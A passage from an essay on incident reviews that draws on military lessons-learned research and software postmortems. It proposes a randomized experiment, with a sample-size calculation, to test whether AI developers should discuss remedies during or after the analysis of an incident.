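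One way to connect the analysis with the remedy is to include investigators and owners in the group that develops the remedy. In a 2020 article in *European Security*, Tom Dyson, a specialist in international relations, studied how armed forces carry out remedial action, using research on cross-functional teams, which bring together people from different parts of an organisation. He interviewed personnel from the British Army, the German armed forces and NATO's lessons centre. He argues that militaries have to combine new knowledge with what the organisation already knows, and identifies six dimensions of cross-functional teams that affect how well they do this.

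For the NATO headquarters in the invented exercise, such a team might include an analyst who studied the delayed blood request, a logistics officer, the contractor's engineer and whoever trains supply staff. The engineer could say at once whether the proposed test was practical, and the analyst could object if a cheaper version no longer addressed the cause. Interviews like Dyson's are good evidence of what helps or hinders these teams, but weaker evidence that the teams' remedies prevent more failures.

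Dyson also writes that by 2020 the British Army had a steering group that directed work on lessons. The group passed lessons it could not resolve to a more senior committee, which could send them on to the army's executive committee. An AI company could escalate disagreements in the same way when one team proposes a remedy and another refuses to build it.

Software companies have a similar gap, although their investigators often work beside the people who write the fixes. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) examined 13 public incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. The reports listed 50 lessons, 29 of which had at least one planned action. The findings are preliminary, and a lesson without an action isn't necessarily a failure. The company may have recorded the action elsewhere, or engineers may remember the lesson when they next make a similar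 decision.

Sillito and Pope began their research partly because of a 2018 lunch where engineers at a large technology company discussed a failure that had affected millions of users. A change to a configuration file had triggered it, and the official lesson was "configuration is code". The engineers couldn't agree on what that meant for their work. They had fixed the specific faults, but configuration changes kept causing incidents. Having to name a remedy while writing the lesson might have shown them that it was too vague to act on.

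A review that concentrates on understanding can still lead to a specific remedy. In an example from *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, a security engineer disabled some options in a networking library that teams across the company used. Days later, another team released a new version of its software and caused an outage. Through the incident analysis, the company learned that the security team didn't know who was using which version of the library. The company began tracking versions, and the security team began asking teams on old versions what was keeping them from upgrading, a remedy that applies well beyond the original fault. The same company let teams decline remedies, so a low completion rate there might reflect sensible choices.

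A high completion rate can also be misleading, because the completed remedies may be weak. The New York hospital, for example, could have completed its plan for the lost sponge by mentioning the counting policy at two meetings. Researchers therefore need to measure how strong remedies are as well as whether they were completed.

### A test that AI developers could run

An AI developer could compare the two formats using incidents it already reviews. It would include only incidents that staff had contained and for which a few days' delay would do little harm, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong delivery times after a model update. Staff would sort the incidents by type and severity, then randomly assign each one to a format before anyone chose the facilitator.

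Both formats should have two meetings of the same length, two days apart, with the same people invited to both. Participants could discuss remedies from the start in the combined format, but only in the second meeting in the separated format. If the developer compared one long meeting with two short ones, it couldn't tell whether any difference came from the rule about remedies or from the extra time to think between meetings. A developer with enough incidents could add a single meeting as a third format, since most teams hold only one.

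The people scoring the remedies should not know which format produced them. They could use the three levels in the table above, but they should judge each incident by its strongest remedy rather than by the percentage of weak ones, because that percentage goes up whenever a team adds a reminder to its list. The scale will need adjusting for AI. Retraining a model is a large technical change, but it only makes bad behaviour less likely, so it may rank below a sealed network. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that a severe alert is false would count as weak because it depends on people, even if it is useful.

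The number of incidents needed depends on how large a difference the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number for each format is roughly:

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the proportions of incidents with a given outcome under the two formats. If similar failures recur after 20% of incidents in one format and 10% in the other, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 196. The percentages in the table are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the task.

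| Outcome for each incident | Assumed difference | Incidents per format |
|---|---|---|
| At least one remedy above the administrative level | 30% against 50% | About 90 |
| Main remedy finished and checked within 90 days | 50% against 70% | About 90 |
| A similar failure within six months | 20% against 10% | About 200 |

Few developers review 400 comparable incidents in a year, so several might have to pool their results. A company such as incident.io, which already records follow-up tasks for its customers, could organise the pooling. Outside researchers should do the scoring and analysis, because the company's co-founder has argued publicly for discussing remedies during the review.

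AI developers can also measure recurrence faster than hospitals can. Before each review, somebody who won't attend it could write 20 variations on the incident and keep them hidden until the remedy is in place. Engineers would then run the variations on a copy of the system and count the failures. For the retailer's forgetful chatbot, these might be long conversations about different products, countries and complaints. A remedy that fixed only the original conversations would score badly, and the developer would know without waiting six months.

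Some problems would remain. A facilitator who prefers one format may run it better, and engineers who attend both kinds of review may carry habits from one to the other. Assigning whole teams to a format would reduce this carryover, but the developer would then need more incidents, because incidents within one team tend to resemble one another. Somebody should also listen to recordings of the meetings to check that participants kept to the rule, because if people in the separated format mention fixes in the first ten minutes anyway, the experiment is comparing two combined reviews.

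The developer should also record which fixes engineers made before the review and why managers rejected any remedies. Otherwise, readers of the record could not tell whether a team had rejected a remedy for good reason or forgotten it.

Results from ordinary incidents might not apply to an event like the attack on Hugging Face. Such events are too rare for this kind of experiment, and no company could choose at random how to review one while regulators, lawyers and the victims were waiting for answers.
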